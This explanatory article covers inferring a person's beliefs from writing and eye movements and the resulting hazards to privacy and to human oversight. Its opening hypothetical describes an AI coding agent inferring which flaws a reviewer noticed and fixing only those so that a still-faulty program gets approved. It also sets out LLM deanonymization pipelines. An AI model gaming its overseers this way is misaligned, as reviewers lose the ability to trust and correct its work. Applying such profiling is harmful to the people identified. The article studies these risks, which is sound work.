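# Inferring a person's beliefs from behavior: the hazards for privacy and for human oversight

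## What belief inference is, and why overseers are a special case

Belief inference means estimating what a person knows or takes to be true from behavior that does not state it. People do this all the time. A teacher, for example, may work out from a pupil's wrong answer which rule the pupil has misremembered. AI systems can do it too, from a person's writing, eye movements and choices. The result may expose something the person never chose to tell anyone. A further hazard arises when the person is an overseer, meaning a rater, reviewer, auditor or judge whose job is to check the work of an AI system or another person. Whoever produced the work can then use the estimate to predict the overseer's verdict and fit the work to that prediction.

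Suppose, for example, that an AI coding agent submits a program change with four flaws, and a software engineer reviews it. She asks why one function accepts an empty list. She goes back twice to the loop that calls the function, scrolls quickly through a second file, and runs the tests for the first file only. She has not yet named any flaws, but an observer with a record of the session could guess that she has noticed the one in the function, probably the one in the loop, and neither of the two in the second file. If the agent made this guess, it could fix the function and the loop, leave the second file alone, and have a good chance of getting approval for a program that still fails.

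Researchers have built parts of such an observer, with friendlier aims. Hijazi, Durães and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Evaluation of Modern Code Reviews Through Intelligent Biometric Program Comprehension*, combined eye tracking with pupil and heart-rate measurements to estimate how well a reviewer understood the code and to mark regions that needed another look. But it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from how someone reads. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 engineers as they reviewed Python files. Some passages were labeled as the output of a fictional AI tool, although people had written all of the code. The engineers' eyes rested up to 60% longer on labeled passages, but the length of their eye jumps, which the researchers used as a proxy for thoroughness, stayed about the same. A reviewer may therefore look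 longer at a passage because of its label rather than because of any flaw in the code.

### Belief, knowledge, preference and attribute

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a belief as the attitude a person has when regarding something as true. The person need not be thinking about it at the time. Knowledge requires more than belief. Most philosophers hold that nobody can know something false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), and a lucky guess does not count either. The reviewer may wrongly believe that the loop runs one time too many, so an observer has to check both the loop and the reviewer before saying that she knows it does. A dishonest author would most like to find a flaw the reviewer has not noticed. In that case she lacks a belief about the flaw, and the evidence for this is mostly behavior that did not happen,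 such as a question she never asked.

Beliefs differ from both preferences and personal attributes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true or false, whereas a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied. A personal attribute, such as age, location or years of experience, need not be a state of mind. An *attribute inference attack* uses a model to deduce such attributes from text or data that do not state them. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* is about one such attribute. Knowing that a radiologist is senior makes it more likely that she holds certain beliefs, but it does not establish whether she saw the nodule on a particular scan.

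These distinctions matter because different combinations of belief and preference can produce the same behavior. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and the responder either accepts or leaves both players with nothing. The example has six types of proposer, each combining one of two preferences (to maximize the proposer's own payoff, or to give both payoffs equal weight) with one of three beliefs about how readily responders accept low offers. Four of the six types offer exactly half. Some do so because they care about fairness, and others because they want the money and expect responders to reject a low offer. An observer who sees only the even split cannot tell which reason led to it.

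A longer record of behavior helps. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people an animated student who walks past a Korean food truck, looks around a corner, sees a Lebanese truck there, and walks back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had wrongly believed that a Mexican truck was around the corner. Each conclusion supports the other, so the observer has to infer belief and desire together. A model that inferred both together agreed well with the viewers across 73 scenarios, though better on desires (a correlation of 0.91) than on beliefs (0.78). These correlations measure only agreement with human viewers, because the animated student had no actual beliefs to check the answers against.

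Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even unlimited observation of a person's behavior is not enough to separate their goals from their way of pursuing them, and that preferring simple explanations does not fix the problem. Their result concerns goals, but an observer who cannot tell a mistake from an unusual goal will also have trouble identifying a false belief.

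### The general form of the inference

Most formal accounts of belief inference use Bayes' rule:

P(belief | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | belief) × P(belief)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". In words, the probability that a person holds a belief, given what they did, is proportional to how likely someone with that belief would be to act that way, multiplied by how likely the belief was before anyone saw the behavior. The observer computes this product for every candidate belief, then scales the results so that they add up to one. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to train AI helpers that infer a person's goal from their movements, extending "belief" to cover any mental state.

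The probabilities here are the observer's. For example, the observer may be 90% sure that the reviewer is only 60% sure the loop is faulty.

Most of the difficulty is in estimating the middle term, P(behavior | belief). If a reviewer would linger on a passage just as long whether or not she had noticed its flaw, then lingering gives no information about whether she noticed it, and the estimate doesn't change. This is a formal reason to doubt that AI can infer everything about a person from any data, an idea that *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) criticizes. Intuitions about this term can be badly wrong, as studies of radiologists show. Kundel and colleagues, whose results appear in *Spatial and time domain analysis of eye-tracking data*, sorted the errors radiologists make when they search chest images for lung cancer. The radiologist never looked directly at the abnormality in 30% of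 the errors, looked but did not recognize it in 25%, and looked but dismissed it in 45%. So in 70% of the errors, the radiologist had looked at the abnormality. Radiologists even look longer where they miss an abnormality than where they find one, according to research that *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* cites. In code review, by contrast, earlier work that Khojah and colleagues cite found that longer looks at faulty code went with more bugs found. An observer who applied the pattern from one task to the other could get the direction of the relationship wrong.

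### The privacy hazard and the oversight hazard

The privacy hazard is that something undisclosed becomes known. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a woman who asks a chatbot to help her write a short email requesting sick leave. She has said nothing about her role at work, her relationship with her manager or her health, yet a language model can plausibly infer all three. The researchers showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences from the users' own conversations. The users were generally more curious than distressed. They were uncomfortable mainly when an inference misrepresented them, or when it was correct but they had not expected the system to use it that way. They minded advertisers having the inferences much more than they minded the chatbot's provider having them.

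Employees whose employer holds their profile are in a worse position than the eighteen people who looked at their own profiles in a study. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), researchers asked the chatbot to design a covert product for profiling employees. It drafted a specification for estimating, from work patterns, how far each employee agreed with management and how likely each was to file a formal complaint. The specification does not prove that the product would work, but an employer could still deny someone a promotion because of a wrong estimate, so the privacy hazard does not depend on accuracy. It also does not depend on anyone reading the profile. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) points out that an inference can become visible to other people through the way a personalized system behaves.

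The hazard for oversight is that the party being judged can predict the overseer's mistakes and aim for work that passes without being good. This threatens independent judgment, meaning a verdict that rests on the evidence and that the party being judged has not shaped. (For a panel, independence also requires that the members do not share their errors.) An examiner who passes every correct proof and fails every incorrect one is perfectly predictable, but the only way to exploit that is to write correct proofs. The hazard is more serious when the overseer is also an evaluator, whose verdicts serve as an AI system's training signal or test score, because training could then favor an evaluation simulator, a system that answers with whatever its evaluator would believe.

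Either hazard can occur without the other. A judge who has published her views for twenty years loses no privacy when a litigant reads them, but her next ruling may still be easy to predict. The employee profile invades privacy even though the employees are not judging anyone's work. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) also lists privacy and deception as separate risks of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and predict their behavior from them. The effect of an estimate also depends on who receives it. *Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis* (2024) describes a system that compares a radiologist's report and gaze with the image to point out abnormalities she missed. Because this estimate goes to the overseer herself, it should improve her judgment.

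### Three steps from inference to a changed verdict

For the oversight hazard to do damage by this route, three things have to happen.

1. The party infers the overseer's belief. In the code review, the agent works out which flaws the engineer has noticed.
2. The party adapts its output to that belief. The agent repairs those flaws and leaves the others because of what it inferred.
3. The verdict changes. The engineer approves a program that she would otherwise have sent back.

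Evidence that one step occurs does not show that the next one does. A system may estimate beliefs well but never use the estimates. Zhang and colleagues write these two operations as separate equations, one for the probability of each mental state and another for choosing an action based on those probabilities. Even when a system adapts its output, the output can fail to influence the overseer. If each step succeeded 60% of the time given the one before, all three would succeed about 22% of the time.

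*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, could adapt its message to a target's beliefs when given them but could not find them out for itself. The persuader had to get the target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts about them and withholding others. Which facts would work depended on what the target already knew and valued. In one condition the persuader could see this information, and in the other the persuader had to ask for it or infer it. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 succeeded in 65% of games with the information and 6% without it, against a chance level of about 10%. Human persuaders succeeded in 22% of games with the information and 29% without it.

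People then replaced the program as targets, playing characters with assigned values. With the targets' knowledge and values hidden, o3 now succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%. Revealing this information to o3 did not significantly improve its success rate. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without explicitly reasoning about their minds, for instance through rhetoric. This evidence is thinner, with 43 games for o3 in the hidden condition, and human targets may have made inference easier by volunteering information that the program withheld. o3 is also an old model, so its 6% is a poor guide to what current systems can do. Even so, a changed choice does not prove that the persuader inferred a belief, and a persuader that fails to infer beliefs may still do harm.

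### Accuracy, base rates and AUROC

Studies of the inference step often report accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right. Accuracy means little without the base rate, the share of cases that contain what the system is meant to detect.

Suppose a program has ten flaws and the reviewer has noticed two of them. An observer knows only how many seconds she spent on each flawed passage: 9 and 4 for the two she noticed, and 6, 5, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 for the eight she missed. An observer who ignores the times and always answers "missed" is right 80% of the time. One who answers "noticed" for five seconds or more, and "missed" otherwise, is right 70% of the time.

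Yet the reading times do carry information, as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) shows. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Pairing each noticed flaw with each missed one gives 16 pairs, and the noticed flaw has the longer reading time in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Answering "missed" every time gives every case the same rank and scores 0.5.

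AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so an observer cannot use it to judge how far to trust a single answer. The five-second rule gives the answer "noticed" three times, and only one of those answers is correct. If the reviewer had noticed half of all the flaws and the rule's error rates were unchanged, two out of three such answers would be correct.

Hijazi and colleagues' models predicted the quality of code reviews with 87.77% accuracy. That result is strong if good and poor reviews were equally common, but weak if six in seven were good, because answering "good" every time would then score almost 86%. The rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual performance is better evidence, because giving the same answer every time cannot produce it. Both figures measure how well the models predicted a review's overall quality, not whether the reviewer noticed a particular flaw.

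For a party that wants to slip something past a reviewer, the base rate may be more useful than any signal from her. In the example, an agent that always predicts she will miss a flaw is right 80% of the time without watching her. If it makes that prediction only for the seven passages on which she spent less than five seconds, it is right six times out of seven, or about 86%.

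## Inferring beliefs from what people write

Someone who has never watched an overseer at work may still have something the overseer wrote, such as comments on a program, posts on a forum or questions to a chatbot. A language model can estimate the writer's opinions from that text. It can also identify the writer, and anyone can then look up what that person has said elsewhere. So far, the evidence that models can identify writers is much stronger than the evidence that they can infer writers' opinions.

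### How an attribute inference attack works

Most attacks on text have aimed to infer personal attributes rather than beliefs. Staab and colleagues introduced the attribute inference attack in 2023, when they showed that language models could infer a person's location, occupation and income from ordinary online posts. As *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) notes, they also observed that a skilled investigator would spot the same clues, so the models' advantage was their lower cost.

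Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, set the attack out formally. The attacker has a text t and a list of attributes to find, such as age, location and gender. Wrapping the text in instructions gives a prompt:

P(t) = Prefix ⊕ F(t) ⊕ Suffix

F formats the text, ⊕ joins strings end to end, and the prefix and suffix tell the model which attributes to report. The model M returns a guess ŷⱼ for each attribute j, and the attacker compares it with the true value yⱼ. The attacker's aim is to choose the model and prompt that get the most attributes right on average:

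maximize E[ Σⱼ 1(ŷⱼ = yⱼ) ]

Here 1(…) equals 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, Σ adds these up over the attributes, and E averages over people and their texts. The attacker tunes only the prompt and does not retrain the model.

*Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) quotes a comment from SynthPAI, a collection of synthetic posts for testing attacks that infer personal details from text. The fictional writer says that turning 30 was no trouble and that "folks respected me driving them around more". The comment doesn't mention a job, but the correct answer for occupation is taxi driver. Suppose the attacker asks a model for the writer's age, occupation and sex, and it answers 30, taxi driver and male. If the writer is a 30-year-old woman, the attack scores two out of three.

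This score weights every attribute equally, although a random guess is right about half the time for sex and almost never for place of birth. It also gives no credit for declining to guess. Yan and colleagues report accuracy of around 50% for open-source models reading unprotected text. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports a higher figure for GPT-4 agents that profiled Reddit users. The researchers checked 1,000 of the inferred attributes by hand, and at least 85% were correct. But that check covered only attributes the agents chose to infer, so it does not measure how many they missed. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably do better.

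An attacker could apply the same formula to a belief by replacing "occupation" with "thinks the loop runs one time too many". The answer would be hard to score, because a researcher can ask a volunteer's age but usually has no record of a belief the volunteer never stated. According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks from language models, these attacks typically search for a fixed set of attributes such as age, gender and location. Their success rates therefore don't show whether a model could infer a belief from the same text.

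### From a text to a name

Lermen and colleagues went further and tried to identify the writers. In one test, they took people's LinkedIn profiles and used a four-step pipeline to look for the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum.

1. Extract. A language model summarizes each forum account's posts as a short biography, covering whatever the person has let slip about jobs, places and interests.
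2. Search. An embedding model turns each biography into a list of numbers, so that similar biographies get similar numbers. The program retrieves the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile out of about 89,000.
3. Reason. A cheap model picks the most likely of the 100 or abstains. A stronger model then compares the chosen account with the profile in detail.
4. Calibrate. The stronger model reports its confidence, and the attacker sets a threshold below which the pipeline names nobody.

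A higher threshold raises precision, the share of the pipeline's answers that are correct, and lowers recall, the share of findable people whom it correctly names. The researchers used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, the pipeline found 45.1% of the people. The embedding search alone found 4.4%, and an older statistical method, designed to identify people from their Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having models reason about the candidates.

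The other tests split each person's Reddit history in two and tested whether the pipeline could match the halves. In one, the only evidence was which films people had discussed and what they thought of them. Recall at 99% precision was 2.8% among 9,781 users, but it depended heavily on how much people had written. At 90% precision, it rose from 3.1% for users with one film in common between the two halves to 48.1% for those with ten or more. Another test used 5,000 users' comments from before and after a one-year gap, mixed with the comments of 5,000 other people. Here the researchers replaced the confidence scores with a tournament, in which a model repeatedly judged which of two proposed matches was more plausible. The pipeline identified about a third of the users at 99% precision.

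People who openly link their accounts probably reveal more about themselves than people who want to stay hidden, so these recall figures may be too high. Lermen and colleagues argue that precision should carry over better to real targets. But in most of their tests every person sought was somewhere in the pool, and precision depends on that base rate:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people sought who are in the pool. Of those people, the attack names a share T correctly and matches a share W to the wrong account. F is the share of people outside the pool whom it matches to an account anyway. Suppose T is 50% and W and F are both 2%. Precision is then 96% if everyone sought is in the pool, 71% if one in ten is, and 20% if one in a hundred is. An attacker can respond by raising the threshold. In the test with the one-year gap, a version of the pipeline without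 the tournament could still name about 9% of findable users at 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 had a match.

Newer models can sometimes identify an author without the pipeline. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models a single text, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year, and it also named many authors of anonymous peer reviews. The Reddit comments appeared after its training data ended, so it could not have memorized them. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it named the right author 87% of the time.

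Questions to a chatbot can identify people too, even though they are usually short. Some services forward users' prompts to AI companies without the users' names or addresses. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could still match such prompts to customers it already knew by comparing the prompts' embeddings with those of earlier conversations. When allowed to mistake up to 10% of unknown users for known ones, the method correctly matched at least one conversation for 50–75% of known users in a set of coding sessions, but for no more than about 10% in a set of general chats. The coding set had only about 30 known users, compared with 500 to 1,500 in the general set, so part of the difference may come from having fewer people to choose between.

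### From a name to the person's opinions

An attacker who identifies an anonymous person may be able to learn their opinions from their public record. Lermen and colleagues used an AI agent with web search to identify scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. Of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent identified nine correctly, as far as the researchers could verify by hand. Similar searches cost between $1 and $4 a person. Someone who knows which scientist is speaking can read her papers and learn which methods she trusts and which theories she rejects, even if she mentioned none of this in the interview.

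Reading a published opinion is not belief inference, because the person has stated the belief. But the effect on an anonymous writer may be the same. Reading published opinions reveals what a person believes only when they cover the question and the person has not since changed her mind.

Inferring beliefs also works best on people who have written a lot in public, who are also the easiest to identify. Desai and colleagues asked models to rate their familiarity with each author, and found that the ratings predicted whether the models could identify the author. Fable 5.2 was right about 88% of the time on Reddit users it rated very familiar. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, failed on all 91 stories by authors unknown to it. An overseer who has written little in public is therefore harder to identify, and an attacker who did identify her would have less writing from which to infer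 her beliefs.

All three groups of researchers checked whether they had found the right person or account, but not whether an attacker would infer that person's opinions correctly. A public record would also reveal little about beliefs formed on the job. The code reviewer's old blog posts may show that she dislikes a certain style of loop, but not whether she noticed the faulty loop this morning.

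### Predicting opinions from earlier writing

When a person has no useful public record, a model has to estimate their opinions from other information. Demographic facts, the usual target of attribute inference attacks, are weak evidence. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared a Qwen model's answers with those of real respondents to the European Social Survey. Within countries, the average correlation was 0.027, close to zero. An ordinary regression on age, gender, education, income and left–right position typically reached 0.21, so the model missed most of the modest signal available. Its answers about how people felt about their household income ran in the wrong direction.

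Models can partly infer political alignment, which lies somewhere between an attribute and a belief, from posts about other subjects. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, arguments by 3,511 self-declared Republicans and Democrats on the site Debate.org. They scored it by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over both parties, so that guessing scores about 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.685 on non-political arguments. On non-political Reddit comments, it scored 0.606 when it judged each text separately and 0.799 when the researchers combined each user's texts and counted only the model's most confident predictions. Arguments about religion revealed more about a person's alignment than those about sports or music.

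The Reddit result is less reliable than it looks. The users had not declared a party, so the researchers labeled them by whether they won approval in a conservative or a Democratic forum. This method selects committed partisans, who are probably easier to classify than most people. Even a correct party label is only a rough guide to someone's opinion on a particular question.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the most informative test of predicting opinions, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and have since revised it to use Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults on their lives and their views on society, for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. This is a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes and circumstances. The model then tried to predict each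 person's first answers.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer every time | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

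The interview closed half of the gap between giving the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency. Demographic facts closed about a twentieth of it, and the short paragraph did no better. An attacker who recovered someone's demographic profile perfectly would therefore still know little about that person's opinions. Longer transcripts helped, but the model still got 67.1% right with a random fifth of the transcript, or roughly 1,300 words. With bullet-point summaries it got 68.7% right, nearly as well as with the full interview, which suggests that it relied on what people said rather than how they said it.

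Casual posts would probably reveal less per word than these interviews, though. The interviewer asked about people's views directly, and people stated the answer to about one scored question in ten. The interviews also did not help the model predict how people would act in games played for real money, where it did no better than guessing the average choice for everyone.

An earlier version of the experiment reported a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this means 85% of the rate at which people reproduced their own answers, not 85% of answers correct. On that scale, always giving the most common answer would score about 75% in the revised experiment.

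Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025), in *PrimeX*, tested how much people's written explanations of their opinions help a model predict their other opinions. They asked 858 US residents 30 opinion questions and had them explain nine of their answers in writing. Given a person's demographic facts and those nine answers, GPT-4o predicted the other 21 with 45.2% accuracy. Adding the explanations raised this to 48.1%. The explanations that helped most were more than twice as long as those that helped least, and closer in subject to the questions whose answers the model had to predict. In a harder test, the opinions and explanations the model was given all concerned food and medicine, while the answers it had to predict concerned economic inequality and the country's future. In that test, the explanations raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

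*Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) reports the more positive result that GPT-4o could predict people's attitudes from their answers on dissimilar topics, although it did better when the topics were similar. Opinions on dissimilar topics probably give an observer some information, but add little if the observer already knows the person's demographic profile.

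Results from Debate.org are similarly modest. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) tested how well nine small open-weight models could predict the latest 20% of each of 5,775 users' votes on debates. The topics ranged from whether God exists to whether bishops are worth more than knights in chess. The models' average macro F1 was 50.5% with no information about the person, 56.5% with the person's earlier votes, and 57.8% with demographic facts as well. The best model reached 63.5%. Demographic facts helped most with politics and religion, while earlier votes helped most with subjects such as sports and entertainment. Larger current models might well do better.

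These experiments all concern standing opinions of the kind that surveys and debating sites collect. They did not test whether a model can tell from someone's writing what that person knows about a specific matter, such as a flaw in a program. A party trying to get past an overseer would most want to know this about the overseer.

### What users expect and object to

People are poor judges of what their text reveals. Wang and colleagues showed 240 US adults short SynthPAI comments that each revealed one of eight attributes, and asked them which attributes a model could infer. Participants recognized the revealed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% expected from guessing. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). They also often expected a model to infer attributes that the text did not reveal. When they rewrote the comments to hide the attribute, they succeeded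 28% of the time.

After learning what each comment revealed, 28% of participants were unconcerned about all four comments they had seen, and 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four. Concern hardly varied with the type of attribute revealed. But the comments were about fictional people, and participants might have felt differently about their own comments.

In Monteiro and colleagues' study, 18 ChatGPT users saw inferences about themselves, and 14 were uncomfortable with at least one. They were less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (an average of 1.74 on a five-point comfort scale) than with intrusive inferences they had expected (3.17). One woman saw an inference that she might be socially isolated. She did not dispute it or regret what she had written, but she had not imagined that her earlier conversations could lead to it.

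These inferences went well beyond demographic facts, to goals, relationships and habits of mind, and participants rated 77% of them as accurate. Their ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, since people may agree with a statement vague enough to fit almost anyone. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people judged a chatbot's account of their values after weeks of casual conversation. That study also set out to examine people's perceptions rather than measure how often the chatbot was right. Some errors in Monteiro and colleagues' study occurred because the system treated everything in a conversation as information about the user. For example, one participant had pasted in a job description, and the system took a detail from it as a fact about the participant.

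People did not always accept inferences they thought were accurate. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate but considered 23 of them not worth the system having. One participant objected to inferences about unpublished research because they did not want others to learn what was new in it. Participants were at least as uneasy about outside services that would act on a user's behalf as they were about advertisers, with average comfort ratings of 2.34 and 2.58 respectively.

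## Inferring knowledge from eye movements

Even without any of a person's writing, a model can use a recording of her eye movements as she reads to estimate what she is looking for in a text, whether she has seen something before and, much less reliably, whether she has understood the text.

### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker produces a list of screen positions, each with a time. Software sorts these into events, as Jakobi, Reich and colleagues explain in *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026). A *fixation* is a period when the gaze rests in one place and the reader takes in what is there. A *saccade* is the quick jump to the next fixation, during which the reader sees very little. A *regression* is a saccade back to earlier text. The software then matches the fixations to words and adds up the time spent on each. Programs and settings differ in when they mark the start and end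 of a fixation, so the same recording can yield different reading times.

People tend to look longer at words that are long, rare or unexpected. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is. A word with a one-in-two chance of coming next has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a one-in-1,024 chance has a surprisal of 10 bits. Reading time rises roughly in proportion to surprisal. What a reader expects depends on what she knows, so her reading times carry some information about her knowledge. A programmer who reads "pull" expects "request" to follow, while someone new to programming may pause at "request".

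Having read the whole text before has a similar effect. In *Déjà Vu?* (2025), Meiri, Shubi and colleagues review earlier research which found that people read faster the second time, with fewer and shorter fixations, more skipped words and fewer regressions. The length, frequency and surprisal of the words also affect their reading less. They also trained models to tell a first reading from a second, and report considerable success. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) uses similar measures to predict scores on language tests. But a person may read slowly because the text is new to her, because her English is weak, or because she is taking care.

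### What a reader is looking for

Much of the recent work uses OneStop, a collection of eye-movement recordings from 360 adult native speakers of English. They read *Guardian* articles one paragraph at a time and answered a multiple-choice question after each paragraph, without being able to look back. The 162 paragraphs average 109 words, and each has three possible questions. Half of the participants saw the question before reading the paragraph, so they were looking for particular information. The other half saw it only afterward.

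Shubi, Hadar and Berzak (2024), in *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements*, trained models to tell these two kinds of reading apart. The best single model was right 90.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 59% for reading speed alone. When both the reader and the paragraph were new to it, it was right 88.2% of the time. Using only the first 5% of the fixations, or about 1.5 seconds of a reading that lasted 24 seconds on average, it was right 77.6% of the time.

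Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, went on to infer which of the three questions a reader had in mind. People spend longer on text that bears on their question, so one of the simpler methods weights each word in the paragraph by the time the reader spent on it and picks the question closest in meaning to the result. The task is harder when two questions depend on the same few sentences, because readers with either question spend longer on the same text. The researchers report considerable success at choosing among the three questions, and some progress at reconstructing the question's wording with a language model.

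In the code review, a model like this might show that the engineer is checking how often the loop runs, but it would not show what she decides about the loop.

### Whether a reader has understood

Predicting whether a reader understood a paragraph is much harder. OneStop participants who had not seen the question in advance answered 81.2% of questions correctly. Most of their mistakes (10.3% of all answers) were misreadings of the relevant passage. An observer who always predicted a correct answer would be right 81.2% of the time without an eye tracker. Researchers therefore report AUROC or balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on correct answers with its accuracy on wrong ones. Guessing scores 50% on both measures.

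A model can also score well because its training data included other people reading the same paragraph, or the same person reading other paragraphs. EyeBench, a 2025 benchmark that includes OneStop, tests models separately on new texts, on new readers, and on new readers with new texts.

*LEXIC* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a small neural network on these tests. For each fixation, the network receives the duration, the position, the pupil size, and the length and frequency of the word. Its AUROC was 0.529 on new texts and 0.554 on new readers, only slightly better than guessing. When both text and reader were new, it scored 0.520, but this result varied too much between rounds of testing to distinguish it from guessing. With all three tests pooled, LEXIC scored 0.542, while the best published methods based on language models score between 0.56 and 0.63. LEXIC's advantage is that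 it is small and fast, taking up 166 kilobytes and processing a paragraph in about a thousandth of a second on a laptop.

Even the higher figures may depend little on eye movements. *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (Shubi, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) compared models that used eye movements with one that used only the text and the question. In ordinary reading, the text-only model reached a balanced accuracy of 58.7%, and the best model with eye movements reached 59.2%. Two models that used eye movements but no information about the text scored 51% and 52%. The text-only model could learn from other readers' answers which questions people tend to get wrong. A party hoping that an overseer will misunderstand something would likewise gain more from knowing which passages confuse people than from watching the overseer read.

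The researchers could not tell whether the models were too weak, the wrong answers too few, or the eye movements too uninformative. The answers also measure understanding imperfectly. If every reader who did not know the answer had picked one of the four options at random, about 6% of all answers would have been correct guesses. A model trained on these data would learn to treat those guesses as understanding.

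### Whether a person recognizes something

Models do better at detecting that a person recognizes an item, at least when the person is not trying to hide it. The standard method is the *concealed information test*. *Eye see through you! Eye tracking unmasks concealed face recognition despite countermeasures* (Millen and Hancock, 2019) reports that examiners in Japan carry out about 5,000 of these tests a year, measuring bodily responses such as changes in how well the skin conducts electricity.

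The examiner shows the suspect a detail of the crime, such as the murder weapon, among similar items that had no part in it. This detail is the *probe*, and the other items are controls. A person who knows nothing about the crime has no reason to respond differently to the probe, so a consistently different response suggests recognition. If the examiner asks four questions with five items each, such a person has a 1 in 625 chance, or (1/5)⁴, of responding most strongly to the probe all four times.

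To compare people who respond more or less strongly in general, researchers score each person against that person's own responses to the controls:

z = (response to probe − mean response to controls) / standard deviation of responses to controls

In the eye-movement versions, the response may be how long or how often the person looks. People usually make fewer but longer fixations on a familiar face, because they recognize it as a whole without needing to inspect its parts. When people reread a text, by contrast, their fixations get shorter.

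Millen and Hancock had 48 psychology students deny knowing some of their own lecturers. They gave half of the students no advice on how to hide their recognition and told the other half to move their eyes over every face in the same fixed order. In both groups, fixations were longer on the lecturers students denied knowing than on strangers, by 0.66 standard deviations without the strategy and 0.91 with it. The table gives the AUROC for fixation length and three other signs of recognition.

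| Sign of recognition | No advice | Fixed viewing order |
|---|---|---|
| Longer fixations | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| More fixations on the eyes | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Fewer fixations on the eyes, nose and mouth combined | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Fewer areas of the face viewed | 0.45 | 0.76 |

The strategy removed the best sign but strengthened the others. These figures are probably too high, though. Each is based on a student's average over several faces, compared with the same students' responses to strangers rather than with a separate group who knew none of the lecturers. The result for the eyes also came from an exploratory analysis. Millen and Hancock cite an earlier experiment that reached 0.89 by showing four faces at once and combining two signs. People tended to look at the familiar face first and then avoid it.

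Eye movements reveal recognition more reliably when the person knows the item well. Millen, Hope and Hillstrom (2020), in *Eye spy a liar*, offered students money if they could hide their recognition. Fixation patterns still revealed recognition of faces the students knew personally, whether they were lying or telling the truth. Faces they had learned from photographs just before the test produced no consistent pattern. For familiar places and objects, the only reliable sign of recognition was fewer fixations. A flaw that a reviewer found only hours earlier is probably more like a newly learned face than a familiar one.

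Pupil size may reveal recognition when gaze direction does not. Chen, Mathôt and Akyürek (2026), in *Subtle Gaze and Pupil Dynamics*, showed students a rapid stream of moving faces that sometimes included one of their parents. Gaze position added little. The speed at which the pupil widened identified 55.2% of students when they had to keep looking at a central dot, and 33.3% when they could look where they liked. Both rates are higher than the 22.6% of an earlier version, but the test is not ready for use because even the better rate misses nearly half of the students who recognize a parent.

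### Hiding recognition by controlling gaze

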